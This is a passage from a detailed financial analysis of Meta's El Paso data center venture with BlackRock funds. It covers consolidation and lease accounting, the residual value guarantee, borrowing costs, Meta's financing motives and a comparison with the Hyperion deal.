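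Meta explained its reasoning for Hyperion in its first-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). It concluded that decisions about remarketing the campus have the most effect on that venture's performance. Meta can't direct those decisions, so it is not the primary beneficiary. It presumably reasons the same way about El Paso.

While Meta is the tenant, the rent hardly depends on how well anyone runs the buildings. If a good property manager saved $20 million a year on maintenance, the saving would go to Meta under a triple-net lease, and the venture would earn the same. But once Meta leaves, whoever sells the campus might get $12 billion for it or only $9 billion.

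The first of two good objections is that nobody can remarket an unfinished campus. Until 2028, the main risk to the venture is that the campus will be late or over budget, and Meta manages the construction. Meta could answer that accountants should consider the venture's whole life, and that construction matters less to the venture if Meta has agreed to cover overruns.

The other objection is that remarketing happens only if Meta leaves. Meta alone makes that decision, which could easily matter more to the venture than anything BlackRock does afterwards. A possible reply is that every large tenant can hurt its landlord by moving out, but that doesn't mean it runs the landlord's business. This is reasonable for a tenant in an office tower but less convincing for Meta, which built and occupies the venture's only property and owns a fifth of it.

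Meta's position would have been harder to defend under the rules in force before 2010, when the primary beneficiary was generally the party that absorbed most of a VIE's expected losses. Meta's guarantee covers falls in value for 16 years, so Meta might well have been that party. After the financial crisis, FASB replaced that test with the present one, which relies more on judgment about who has power over the VIE.

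Even if Meta had to consolidate the venture, the bonds would not automatically go on its balance sheet. The $14 billion campus would appear among Meta's assets, and BlackRock's 80% would normally appear as a stake held by outside owners, not as debt. For the bonds to be included, Meta would also have to be the primary beneficiary of Sopaipilla Investor, which is one level further from Meta than the venture is.

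Because Meta does not consolidate the venture, it uses the equity method, which records its stake as a single asset. That asset grows as Meta contributes money and earns its share of the profits. At the end of March 2026, Meta's balance sheet listed its Hyperion stake at $2.37 billion, about 5% of its maximum exposure to that venture. The El Paso stake should start at around $1.3 billion, Meta's net contribution at closing, and rise to about $2.8 billion as construction proceeds.

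### Who controls the campus during construction?

The lease rules could also require Meta to record the campus. Under ASC 842, a future tenant that controls a building under construction has to record it as its own asset, along with a liability for the money others spend on it. At El Paso, that could put most of BlackRock's $11.2 billion share on Meta's balance sheet by the time the campus opens.

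The test depends on legal rights more than on who supervises the builders. A tenant controls the unfinished building in any of these cases:

- It can take over the unfinished building at any time, for example by paying the landlord.
- The landlord can make it pay for the work done so far, and has no other use for the building.
- It owns both the land and the building.
- It controls the land and hasn't leased it to the landlord for nearly all of the building's useful life.

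Meta clearly controlled the campus while it owned the land and the unfinished buildings. Contributing both to the venture removed the most obvious reason to treat Meta as the owner. Another hyperscaler could use the finished campus, so the landlord probably has an alternative use for it. Meta could still be treated as the owner if it kept a right to take back the half-built campus, but neither company has published the contracts that would show whether it did.

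The transfer seems to have begun in Meta's accounts months before the July announcement. In March 2026, Meta approved a plan to dispose of data center assets carried at $1.48 billion, mostly land and unfinished construction. It expected to contribute them within a year to a third party "for the purpose of co-developing data centers." Meta did not name a site, but the description fits El Paso. If these were the El Paso assets, Meta approved the plan to hand over the campus in the same month it announced that it would invest more than $10 billion there.

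The contribution was worth $2.3 billion by July, about $800 million more than the earlier figure. Continued construction probably explains much of the increase, since Meta spent $118 million in the first quarter alone on assets it was holding for sale. The rest could be a gain on the transfer, or the two figures could cover different property.

### What will Meta record when the lease starts?

A tenant records a lease on its balance sheet when the landlord makes the property available. At El Paso that should be around 2028, so for now Meta discloses the rent only as a commitment in the notes to its accounts. Once the lease starts, Meta will have to record a liability for the rent. Companies used to be able to leave ordinary rental contracts off the balance sheet, but ASC 842 ended that for nearly all leases longer than a year. Meta already had about $28 billion of operating lease liabilities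 in March.

The size of the liability depends on how long Meta expects to stay. Meta has to count the first four years and any extension it is "reasonably certain" to use. The table uses the earlier estimate of $1.6 billion a year in rent and discounts future payments at 5.5%, an assumed borrowing rate for Meta.

| Years of rent counted | Total rent | Liability at the start of the lease |
|---|---|---|
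| 4 | $6.4 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 8 | $12.8 billion | $10.1 billion |
| 20 | $32 billion | $19.1 billion |

If Meta counts only four years, the liability will also shrink quickly. After three years it would be about $1.5 billion, even though Meta would be a year away from either renewing the lease or risking a large guarantee payment.

The guarantee adds to the liability only by the amount Meta will probably have to pay. If Meta thinks a payment is possible but unlikely, it records nothing, even if the payment could be $6 billion. That is why Meta has recorded no liability for the Hyperion guarantee, which has a starting threshold of about $28 billion.

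Companies apply a similar test to lawsuits. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a $25 billion penalty in a case about privacy and content moderation. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta planned to appeal but had already recorded a loss of an undisclosed size. Meta would record a loss on the El Paso guarantee only if it expected to leave and expected the campus to be worth less than the threshold.

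### Is it an operating lease or a finance lease?

An operating lease resembles ordinary renting, while a finance lease resembles buying the property with borrowed money. Under ASC 842, a lease is a finance lease if it meets any of five tests. Nothing the companies have announced suggests that Meta will own the campus when the lease ends or has an option to buy it. The four-year lease covers a small part of the building's life, and the campus isn't so specialized that only Meta could use it.

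The remaining test is much closer. The tenant adds the present values of the rent and the residual value it has guaranteed. If the total is "substantially all" of the property's fair value, commonly taken to mean at least 90%, the lease is a finance lease. For this test, Meta has to count the whole guaranteed amount, even if it thinks a payment is unlikely.

Here is a rough calculation for El Paso, assuming that the threshold is $11 billion at the end of year four:

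| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Present value of four years' rent | 5.6 |
| Present value of the $11 billion guaranteed | 8.9 |
| Total | 14.5 |
| 90% of the campus's $14 billion cost | 12.6 |

The total is well over the limit, so on these assumptions the lease would be a finance lease. The total would stay under the limit only if the finished campus were worth more than about $16 billion, or if the threshold fell below about $8.7 billion by the end of year four. A finished campus with power might well be worth more than it cost. A threshold that low is less plausible, because the bondholders would probably still be owed about $11.3 billion then and would want the guarantee to cover it.

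Even if Meta had a finance lease, its lease liability would still be about $5.6 billion. ASC 842 measures the liability the same way for operating and finance leases, and it counts only the guarantee payments that Meta will probably owe. The lease's classification therefore doesn't explain why the $13 billion guarantee adds nothing to Meta's liabilities.

How a lease is classified still affects other figures. Meta includes principal payments on finance leases in the capital expenditure it reports to investors, but counts rent on operating leases as an operating expense.

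The more serious problem would be the land and buildings that Meta handed over. In a sale and leaseback, if the leaseback is a finance lease, the seller hasn't sold anything for accounting purposes. It keeps the property on its balance sheet and treats the money it received as a loan. It is debatable how far those rules apply to a half-built campus, most of which Meta never owned, but if they do, Meta needs the El Paso leases to be operating leases.

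In its note on the Hyperion venture, Meta gave the rent, the threshold and its conclusion that guarantee payments are not probable. The note doesn't show the calculation or state whether the leases are operating or finance leases, so a reader can't check how the guarantee affected the result.

### Can all of Meta's assumptions be true?

To keep both the later rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet, Meta has to believe that it isn't reasonably certain to stay and that it probably won't have to pay for leaving. Both beliefs can be true across a wide range of probabilities, even though they sound contradictory.

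FASB sets no percentages, but accountants often take "reasonably certain" to mean a chance of about 75% or more, and "probable" is also a high standard. Suppose that half of the scenarios in which Meta leaves after year four involve a guarantee payment:

| Chance that Meta renews | Does Meta count the rent for years 5–8? | Chance of a guarantee payment | Does Meta record a payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
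| 95% | Yes | 2.5% | No |
| 70% | No | 15% | No |
| 40% | No | 30% | No |

In the 70% case, Meta can reasonably record nothing beyond the first four years, even though it will very likely face further costs. It has a 70% chance of owing another $6.4 billion in rent and a 15% chance of having to pay for a shortfall. If the average shortfall is $6 billion, these costs, weighted by their probabilities, come to about $5.4 billion before discounting. Meta can leave them out because US rules apply a separate cutoff to each possible cost, not to their combined probability.

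Moody's warning about short leases with guarantees is therefore right about the economics, but that doesn't mean Meta is breaking the rules. FASB chose these cutoffs partly because a tenant that can really leave doesn't owe rent for the years after it could leave.

It's more debatable whether Meta can claim that it isn't reasonably certain to exercise the first renewal. Under ASC 842, a company has to consider how important the property is to its business, what moving would cost and what it would lose by leaving. For a gigawatt campus full of Meta's servers, all three factors strongly favor renewal, and a possible guarantee payment is another reason to stay.

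On the other hand, Meta will make the judgment when the lease starts, four years before it has to choose, by which time its first chips will probably be near the end of their useful lives. Meta said the Hyperion venture provides "strategic optionality and flexibility", which would mean little if it was sure to stay for 20 years. The case for leaving out years 9 to 20 is strong, but leaving out years 5 to 8 is much harder to justify if Meta still expects computing power to be scarce in 2028.

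Meta would also have to reassess how likely it is to renew the lease if it later did something that made leaving much less likely. For example, if it installed a new generation of servers in year three and expected to use them there until year seven, it would be hard to claim that it was still undecided about renewing. It would then have to add the next four years of rent to its liabilities.

The same uncertainty helps Meta in the consolidation test. If Meta were certain to stay for 20 years, remarketing would matter only when the buildings were old, and Meta would find it hard to argue that remarketing affected the venture more than anything else. Meta's accounting is therefore most persuasive if there is a real chance that it will leave early.

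### What did Ernst & Young flag?

Ernst & Young, Meta's auditor, identified the Hyperion venture as a critical audit matter in its report on Meta's 2025 accounts. Under US auditing rules, a critical audit matter is an issue that the auditor discussed with the board's audit committee, that relates to material figures or disclosures, and that required especially difficult judgment. It isn't a warning that Meta's accounting is wrong; an auditor who believes a company has made a material error has to qualify its opinion or reject the accounts.

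The label shows that the answer wasn't obvious. Meta itself wrote that "significant judgment is required" to decide which activities matter most to the venture. Another company with the same contracts might have reached a different conclusion, and its auditor might have accepted that too.

Ernst & Young's audit report on Meta's 2025 accounts doesn't cover El Paso, because Meta and BlackRock formed the venture seven months after the year ended. Meta's quarterly accounts are unaudited, so the first audited accounts to include El Paso will be those for 2026, which Meta should publish in early 2027.

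### What has Meta disclosed since the deal?

Meta filed its second-quarter report on 30 July, two days after announcing the venture. That report's balance sheet was for 30 June, when Meta still owned the site. If the deal closed on schedule, the 30 September balance sheet was the first without the site.

Coverage of both reports focused on Meta's total commitments, which grew very quickly. The table shows amounts in billions of dollars.

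| End of month, 2026 | Leases not yet begun | Other commitments Meta can't cancel | Long-term debt on the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 182.9 | 237.7 | 58.7 |
| June | 279.0 | 349.3 | 83.7 |
| September | 355.7 | 454.5 | 80.9 |

The June figures come from Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* (2026), and most of the September ones from 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). Meta's non-lease commitments are mostly for cloud computing from other companies, and for servers, electricity and consumer devices.

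El Paso probably accounts for only a small part of this. Meta signed about $68 billion of other data center leases in July, with terms of 18 to 20 years, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta's future AI data center lease obligations jump 53%* (2026). Adding those to the June figure gives $347 billion, about $8.7 billion less than the total at the end of September. El Paso's estimated $6.4 billion of initial rent would fit within that gap. But leases drop out of the total when they begin, and Meta may have signed others, so this only shows that the estimate is plausible.

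The July leases show how much the initial term matters. A tenant with a firm 20-year lease has to disclose 20 years of rent. Meta has to disclose only the first four years at El Paso and at Hyperion, where 20 years at the initial rate would cost almost $62 billion. Comparing two hyperscalers' lease commitments therefore requires knowing how long their leases are. Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026) put the future data center leases of the largest cloud companies at more than $700 billion in March. Such totals will understate the likely rent if more companies copy Meta's short terms.

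News reports in October put Meta's future spending commitments at $825 billion. The leases, the other commitments and up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity that Meta may have to buy add up to that figure, so it apparently excludes the guarantees at Hyperion and El Paso, whose starting thresholds total about $41 billion.

Guarantees count toward the maximum exposure a company must disclose for a VIE it doesn't consolidate. For El Paso, that would be the roughly $22 billion estimated earlier. This is a worst case, but it is useful because it includes exposure that the balance sheet leaves out.

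### How much debt should an outsider count?

Larry McDonald, a Wall Street strategist, has argued that Meta's off-balance-sheet financing grew from about $35 billion to about $600 billion, according to 金融界. The larger figure is close to the sum of Meta's leases and other commitments in the summer of 2026, but not all of those are financing. If Meta agrees to buy cloud computing next year, it commits to a future payment without borrowing any money. The El Paso deal is much closer to borrowing, because investors are paying for a building now and expect Meta's rent to repay them.

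The rating agencies S&P and Moody's add lease liabilities to a company's reported debt when they judge how much it owes, and they can also count guarantees and leases that haven't started.

The table shows how different choices would change Meta's $80.9 billion of long-term debt. It illustrates the method and isn't either agency's own calculation.

| What the analyst adds | Amount | Increase in debt |
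|---|---|---|
| Present value of El Paso's first four years of rent | $5.6 billion | 7% |
| All of the El Paso bonds | $12.55 billion | 16% |
| The El Paso and Hyperion bonds | About $39.6 billion | 49% |

An analyst who adds the bonds to Meta's debt shouldn't also add the full rent and guarantee, because much of that money would repay the same bonds.

Even the largest adjustment would leave Meta with about $120 billion of debt, less than its operations would generate in cash in a year at the second-quarter rate of $31.9 billion a quarter. Adding back El Paso alone would therefore be unlikely to change Meta's rating. The $355.7 billion of leases that haven't begun matter far more, and most of them appear to be conventional long leases that don't involve an investment firm such as BlackRock or Blue Owl.

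After Meta disclosed its new total, the annual cost of insuring its debt against default for five years rose on 22 October to a record 1.193% of the amount insured, and its shares fell by as much as 7.1%, according to 信報's *Meta未來支出承諾激增至8250億美元 股價瀉逾7%*. This suggests that investors consider obligations outside the balance sheet, but they may also have been reacting to news from the day before, when Meta raised its spending plans and reported disappointing profits, and the judge in New Mexico imposed the $25 billion penalty.

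## Why did Meta not build with its own money?

Meta could have paid for the whole El Paso campus itself. At the end of June 2026, four weeks before it announced the venture, it held $90.3 billion in cash and securities it could sell quickly (Meta, 2026). That is about eight times the $11.2 billion that BlackRock's side owes for development.

But Meta had other uses for the money. It also had $83.7 billion of long-term debt, and it had raised almost $25 billion of its cash by selling bonds that quarter. Its operations brought in $31.9 billion from April to June, and it spent $31.1 billion on capital expenditure. That left free cash flow of $784 million, compared with $8.5 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

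Meta had even less cash to spare in the third quarter, when its free cash flow was negative $2.12 billion (EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises*, 2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and securities at the end of the quarter | 90.3 | 82.5 |
| Long-term debt at the end of the quarter | 83.7 | 80.9 |
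| Cash from operations | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| Capital expenditure | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 0.8 | −2.1 |
| Forecast of capital expenditure for 2026 | 130–145 | 135–145 |

*Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026) describes the third-quarter deficit as Meta's first in more than a decade. A $10 billion legal settlement hurt Meta's profits that quarter but probably had little effect on cash, because Meta will pay the states over the next decade (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

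Meta's cash flow could be much worse in the fourth quarter. The company spent about $86 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so even the low end of its full-year spending forecast implies another $49 billion. If operations bring in about as much as they did in the third quarter, Meta will fall $16 billion to $26 billion short of covering its spending. It expects higher revenue in the fourth quarter, which should reduce the gap.

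Meta has not published a capex forecast for 2027. It said only that high investment would continue after 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

EconoTimes reported that in May 2026, Meta's management showed the board three longer-term scenarios in which the company would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars from outside, possibly beginning that fall. The figure comes from advisers' account of what management told them, but Meta included it in an official filing. Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan were working on the El Paso financing that month. Meta could afford one campus, but by then it expected to need far more money than its business would produce.

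### The reasons Meta gave

Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, gave the fullest explanation on an earnings call the day after the announcement. When an analyst asked about the mix of debt and equity, Li said Meta had found it prudent to keep adding "cost efficient long duration sources of capital" for projects with long time horizons, according to the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). She added that Meta had expanded the kinds of financing it considers to include partnerships like the one with BlackRock. Earlier in the call, she had said that Meta's strong balance sheet let it attract capital from a wide range of markets to supplement its own cash flow.

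The need for long-term debt doesn't explain why Meta needed BlackRock, because Meta can borrow for even longer on its own. In April 2026 it sold 40-year bonds, while the El Paso bonds mature in 22 years. Long-term debt does make sense for a long-lived building like a data center, since a company that used five-year loans would have to refinance several times at interest rates nobody can predict.

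Li's point about a wider range of investors is a better explanation, because some investors who want to own infrastructure or lend to a specific project might not buy more of Meta's ordinary bonds.

Mark Zuckerberg said less about the financing and presented the venture as part of Meta's effort to meet demand for computing. Answering a later question, he said that Meta was investing in data centers now but was "not getting value out of them until they're online." Although he did not make the connection, the venture helps with that problem, because BlackRock's side pays most of the construction costs and Meta's rent should begin only around 2028.

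Neither executive said the venture would get the campus finished sooner. The venture can't have sped up the start of construction, because Meta broke ground nine months before the deal. It could still help Meta build faster elsewhere by leaving the company more cash.

On the call, Li described flexibility in buying servers. Meta would secure land and power early, then decide which chips to buy once it knew more about demand. It could do that just as well in a building it owned. She didn't say that Meta could review its computing needs every four years, which would be a natural argument for the El Paso lease. Meta came closer to that argument in October 2025, when it presented the short leases at Hyperion as a source of flexibility.

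### Reasons Meta did not give

Other explanations are inferred from the venture's effects on Meta's finances. Neither Li nor Zuckerberg offered any of them on the call.

One reason is that the venture lowers Meta's reported capex. If Meta had paid BlackRock's $11.2 billion share itself over two and a half years, its capex would have been about $1.1 billion higher each quarter. That is only about 3% of what it spent in the third quarter, but it would have turned the second quarter's small positive free cash flow negative, and investors pay attention to that. Almazora reported that analysts at William Blair, an investment bank, expected investors "to continue to question the financing".

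Part of this effect seems to have begun before BlackRock paid anything. In the second quarter, Meta paid $556 million for assets held for sale, probably including the El Paso site. Meta lists these payments separately from its purchases of property and equipment and does not subtract them when it calculates free cash flow. Subtracting them would have reduced free cash flow from $784 million to $228 million.

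The venture moves much of the campus's cost from Meta's capex in 2026–28 to its operating costs in later years. If Meta treats the El Paso leases as operating leases, the rent will reduce its cash from operations by around $1.6 billion a year.

Meta may also have wanted to protect its credit rating, although the rating agencies would still consider the venture when rating Meta. El Paso's debt is too small to threaten the rating by itself, so the rating is a serious concern only if Meta expects to borrow many times as much.

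The most convincing of these inferred reasons is that Meta wanted to save its own cash and borrowing capacity for servers, which the venture's budget doesn't cover. Few investors would lend for 20 years against chips that may last five, so it makes sense for Meta to use outside money for the buildings and its own for the servers.

### What the October share sale shows about Meta's motives

Meta made its worries about raising money much more explicit in October, when it announced plans for non-voting Class C shares. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026), it could sell these shares "without diluting the voting power" of its existing stock. The filing also explains why a special committee of Meta's board wanted to act quickly, in a passage that Rijo (2026) quotes at length in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*.

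The committee believed Meta had "sufficient capital resources for its current needs". But Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were raising money for AI, or soon would be, and the committee thought it prudent for Meta to raise its own before they took up the available capital.

The passage is about shares, so it doesn't prove why Meta chose BlackRock in July, but it supports Li's explanation. The committee had been meeting for months before the El Paso deal, and the May forecasts were part of the background to both decisions. A company that expects investors' money to become scarce has good reason to develop several ways of raising it before it needs them all.

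In late October, Meta (2026) announced the pricing of its first share sale under this plan. It sold $25 billion of ordinary Class A shares and $12.5 billion of preferred shares that will later convert into ordinary ones, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln* (2026). The preferred shares are unrelated to the $12.55 billion of El Paso bonds. Meta also plans to sell up to $60 billion of Class C shares from 2027.

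Meta will receive most of this money later. It used forward sales for the Class A shares, so it agreed on terms in October but will receive the cash only when the agreements settle. The settlement deadline is 19 November 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026).

Zuckerberg's wish to keep control of Meta probably does not explain why it used BlackRock's money. He has about 60.6% of the votes, and Rijo reports that he told the committee he would not support a significant share sale that reduced his voting power. In July, Meta did not yet have non-voting shares to sell. But it could have sold about $700 billion of stock before he lost his majority, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026), and El Paso's whole development budget is 2% of that. Meta could also have sold more bonds, which carry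 no votes.

### How much more does BlackRock's money cost?

The obvious alternative to the venture was for Meta to sell another $12.55 billion of its own bonds. It had already sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, the same month as the Hyperion deal, and $25 billion in April 2026. Those two sales account for about two-thirds of its long-term debt at the end of June.

Meta's 40-year bonds paid 1.1 percentage points more than Treasuries in October and 1.47 points more in April. In July, Sopaipilla Investor paid 2.875 points more than Treasuries on the venture's debt. If Meta could still have borrowed at April's spread, the venture's debt costs 1.405 points more than Meta's own would have, or about $176 million extra in the first full year.

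That estimate needs two corrections, the first for how long the money is outstanding. Sopaipilla Investor repays its bonds gradually, so the average dollar is outstanding for about 15 years, and investors usually accept a narrower spread on a 15-year bond than on a 40-year bond from the same company. On that basis, Meta would have paid less than 1.47 points, so the extra cost is higher than $176 million.

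The other correction works in the opposite direction. By late July, when the El Paso bonds were on sale, investors had become more reluctant to buy technology debt. The average spread on Meta's debt had widened by about 0.45 points over the previous year, according to The DESK, although some of that widening had happened by April. New Meta bonds sold in July would also have needed a discount to attract buyers.

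The two corrections may roughly cancel out. The table shows the extra cost for a plausible range of spreads on a Meta bond of similar length in late July:

| Assumed spread on Meta's own bonds | Extra spread paid by Sopaipilla Investor | Extra cost in the first full year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points | 1.675 points | $210 million |
| 1.5 points | 1.375 points | $173 million |
| 1.8 points | 1.075 points | $135 million |

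In the middle case, the extra interest adds up to about $1.1 billion by late 2032, when Meta can probably first leave, and about $2.6 billion by 2048. Both totals are based on the same mortgage-like repayments as before, without discounting future payments.

It's fairer to compare El Paso's yield with that of Meta debt of similar length than with that of a 40-year Meta bond. The 30-year Treasury yielded 5.2% in late July, so a 40-year Meta bond with April's spread would have yielded about 6.7%, less than a point below El Paso's 7.5%. That gap makes the venture look cheaper than a comparison of spreads does, but much of the 6.7% would have been the cost of borrowing for 40 years.

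BlackRock's funds also expect a return on their equity. At 12% a year, a $1.3 billion investment would have to return $156 million annually. Meta would pay about $80 million a year to borrow the same amount at 6.2%, so using the funds' money might cost it another $76 million a year. This comparison is less direct because the funds take risks that a lender to Meta would not. They could lose their entire investment, or earn far more than 12% if the campus is still valuable after the bonds are repaid.

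Altogether, the venture probably costs Meta around $250 million a year more than its own bonds would, which is under 0.2% of its planned capex for 2026. If Li was comparing the venture with Meta's bonds, it is hard to see why she called it "cost efficient". The phrase makes more sense as a comparison with selling shares, since shareholders generally expect a higher return than lenders do.

### Does Meta really pay the extra?

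Meta's rent is almost the only income that can cover interest on the El Paso bonds, though Meta does not pay that interest itself. For Sopaipilla Investor to receive another $173 million from its 80% share of distributions, the venture has to collect about $216 million more rent. The other $43 million goes back to Meta as owner of the remaining 20%, so Meta's net cost is still $173 million.

The rent also has to cover interest that comes due before the campus opens. Sopaipilla Investor can pay that interest from the money it raised, but it borrowed most of that money and needs the rent to repay it.

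BlackRock's funds would bear some of the extra interest cost if the two sides fixed the rent before the bond sale and the bonds then sold at a higher yield than planned. This could have happened, because the yield was at the high end of expectations. Large deals often avoid the problem by tying the rent to the final cost of the debt, but neither company has disclosed which approach they used.

### Is the right to leave worth the price?

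Because of the guarantee, Meta is unlikely to have a cheap way out of the data center if it no longer wants it. A cheap exit might have made the extra cost good value.

Suppose Meta had given no guarantee and could return the campus at the end of year four without owing anything more. If there were a 15% chance that Meta would leave when the campus was worth less than the threshold, and the average shortfall were $6 billion, avoiding that loss would be worth about $900 million to Meta. The extra interest up to that point would cost about $1.1 billion, so Meta would lose slightly even without the guarantee. With a 30% chance, the exit would be worth $1.8 billion, more than the extra interest.

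But Meta's guarantee removes most of this benefit, because leaving saves Meta money only in cases the guarantee doesn't cover. If those cases made up a fifth of the total, the right to leave would be worth $180 million to $360 million, much less than the extra interest.

However, Meta gives up most of the gain if the campus becomes more valuable, because its 20% stake entitles it to only about a fifth of any profit.

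These figures omit some practical benefits of the right to leave. Meta wouldn't have to find a buyer for a gigawatt campus, which could take years and distract its managers. It could also give up some buildings and keep others, if the separate leases allow it. And it wouldn't owe a guarantee payment if it left at the end of year 20. But it's hard to see how these benefits would be worth more than $1 billion to a company that already buys, builds and operates data centers around the world.

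### Is it worth paying more to keep the debt separate?

In return for the extra cost, Meta also avoids borrowing $12.55 billion in its own name. This could save it money elsewhere. If Meta kept selling more of its own bonds, investors would eventually want a higher yield on all the new ones. Borrowing through the venture is worthwhile if it keeps that yield low enough to offset the extra cost.

To recover the extra $173 million a year, the venture would have to lower the yield on Meta's own bonds, and the reduction needed depends on how much more Meta plans to borrow. If Meta sells another $100 billion of bonds, their yield would have to be about 0.17 percentage points lower. If it sells $300 billion, a reduction of 0.06 points would be enough.

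The October and April bond sales allow a very rough estimate of how much new debt raises Meta's borrowing costs. The spread on Meta's 40-year bonds widened by 0.37 points between the two sales. Other things were also affecting technology bonds at the time, but suppose that a third of the change, or about 0.12 points, came from investors having to absorb another $25 billion from Meta. Half as much new debt, which is about what El Paso required, might then add 0.06 points. On these assumptions, the venture loses money if Meta borrows $100 billion more and roughly breaks even at $300 billion. The venture would also have to cover the cost of the funds' equity, so breaking even would take still more borrowing.

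This calculation favors the venture because it assumes that investors treat the El Paso bonds as separate from Meta's, and many probably don't. S&P rated the bonds as a slightly weaker form of Meta debt, and a fund that limits its total exposure to Meta would sensibly count both. In that case, Sopaipilla Investor used up some of the demand that Meta will need for its next bond sale. Only the roughly $1.3 billion of equity from BlackRock's funds clearly came from outside the market for Meta's debt.

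The venture is therefore hard to justify as a way to pay for a single data center, but easier to justify as part of a plan to raise hundreds of billions of dollars, as Meta's management forecast in May.

### Meta still builds most of its capacity alone

Meta does not use partnerships for most of its data centers, so it presumably doesn't think they are generally better than ownership. The value of the property and equipment on its balance sheet, including servers, rose by $49 billion after depreciation in the first half of 2026. That is three and a half times El Paso's total development budget. In October, Meta said it would pay for its expansion with a mix of operating cash flow, investment-grade debt, partnerships and equity, according to Almazora. Partnerships like El Paso supply a fairly small part of the money.

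The biggest counterexample is Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana. Meta is expanding it to 5 gigawatts and owns the expansion alone. Blue Owl's funds have a stake only in the first part, which has a budget of $27 billion. At El Paso's cost per gigawatt, that budget would pay for about 2 gigawatts. The other 3 would cost around $42 billion before servers, three times as much as El Paso.

The expansion is strong evidence that Meta did not form the El Paso venture mainly so that it could leave. A multi-gigawatt expansion will take years to build, and demand is hardest to predict that far ahead. If Meta had mainly wanted the right to leave, it should have wanted outside owners for the expansion at least as much as in El Paso.

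It also makes it less likely that Meta's main aim was to reduce its reported capex. Moving $42 billion of construction to a venture would have reduced capex much more than moving $11.2 billion did, and Meta already had a partner in Louisiana that knew the site.

Meta may not own the whole Louisiana expansion permanently. In the spring of 2026, El Paso looked like a campus that Meta was building alone, although Meta had probably already approved the plan to hand it over. Meta could likewise use its own money to start construction quickly in Louisiana, then bring in investors once it has progress to show them.

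That approach would fit Li's explanation well. Meta can start with its own cash, its cheapest and fastest source of money, and look for partners when cash gets tight or investors offer good terms. By late 2026 its cash was getting tight, so its decision about who will own the rest of Hyperion should be a better test of its motives than El Paso was.

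## How does El Paso differ from Meta's Hyperion deal?

Meta first used this structure in October 2025 to pay for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. *AI烧钱开始涨价！Meta再融资120亿美元，借钱成本明显上升*, 赵's Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, says S&P analyst Viviane Gosselin described the El Paso deal as almost a copy. The contracts are very similar, but Meta's partner, the way the banks sold the bonds and the price of the debt all changed.

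### The Hyperion deal

Meta expected to spend $10 billion on Hyperion when it began construction in December 2024, according to *Meta’s Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town* (Stan, 2026). By September 2025 it was seeking $26 billion of debt for a much larger campus, and Meta's guarantee had led lenders to compete for the deal. The bond manager PIMCO became the anchor lender, the investor whose large commitment makes the rest of a deal possible.

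Meta announced the Hyperion venture on 21 October 2025. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital took 80% and Meta kept 20%, and they agreed to share about $27 billion of development costs in that proportion. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, and received about $3 billion from the venture.

Meta did not put a value on the land and construction. For the net contributions to be 80/20, the land and construction must have been worth about $4.75 billion, which would leave Meta with $1.75 billion in the venture. MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an unsigned compilation of material on the deal, estimates that they were worth $2–3 billion and concludes that Meta took out at least as much as it had put in. Meta valued its stake at $1.83 billion in its accounts at the end of 2025, which fits the $4.75 billion figure much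 better.

As at El Paso, most of the partner's cash was borrowed. PE Insights' *Blue Owl and Meta close record $30bn financing for AI data centre* puts the equity in the package at $2.5 billion, while 李, in *Meta为AI"烧钱"付出代价*, says Blue Owl's funds put in about $3 billion. Both figures are between 8% and 10% of the total raised.

The rest came from bonds Beignet Investor sold on 16 October. MTS lists the amount as $27.294 billion, the yield as 6.581% and the spread as 2.25 percentage points. The bonds mature in May 2049, and Beignet repays the principal gradually. PIMCO bought about $18 billion, roughly two-thirds, and BlackRock was another large buyer. *Meta’s $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street’s hottest new* (Goldman, 2025) called the sale the largest private-debt offering ever.

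### The two deals side by side

| | Hyperion, October 2025 | El Paso, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Development costs | About $27 billion | About $14 billion |
| Planned capacity | 2.064 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| Cost per gigawatt | $13.1 billion | $14 billion |
| Owner of 80% | Blue Owl funds | BlackRock funds |
| Partner's cash at closing | About $7 billion | About $4.9 billion |
| Distribution to Meta | About $3 billion | About $1 billion |
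| Lease | 4 years, extendable to 20 | 4 years, extendable to 20 |
| Expected start of the leases | 2029 | Around 2028 |
| Guarantee | First 16 years, about $28 billion at first | First 16 years, about $13 billion at first |
| Bonds | $27.3 billion, due May 2049 | $12.55 billion, due November 2048 |
| Bonds as a share of development costs | 101% | 90% |
| Ratings | A+ (S&P) | A+ (S&P), AA- (Fitch and KBRA), all provisional |
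| Yield | 6.58% | 7.53% |
| Published spread | 2.25 points | 2.875 points |
| Orders | Placed with a small group; PIMCO took about $18 billion | $20 billion |

The figure for Hyperion's capacity comes from S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. Proximo lists El Paso at 960 megawatts rather than one gigawatt, which would raise its cost to $14.6 billion per gigawatt. El Paso is therefore 7% to 11% more expensive per gigawatt than Hyperion. Nine months of construction inflation or Hyperion's larger scale could explain the difference.

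### What did Meta copy?

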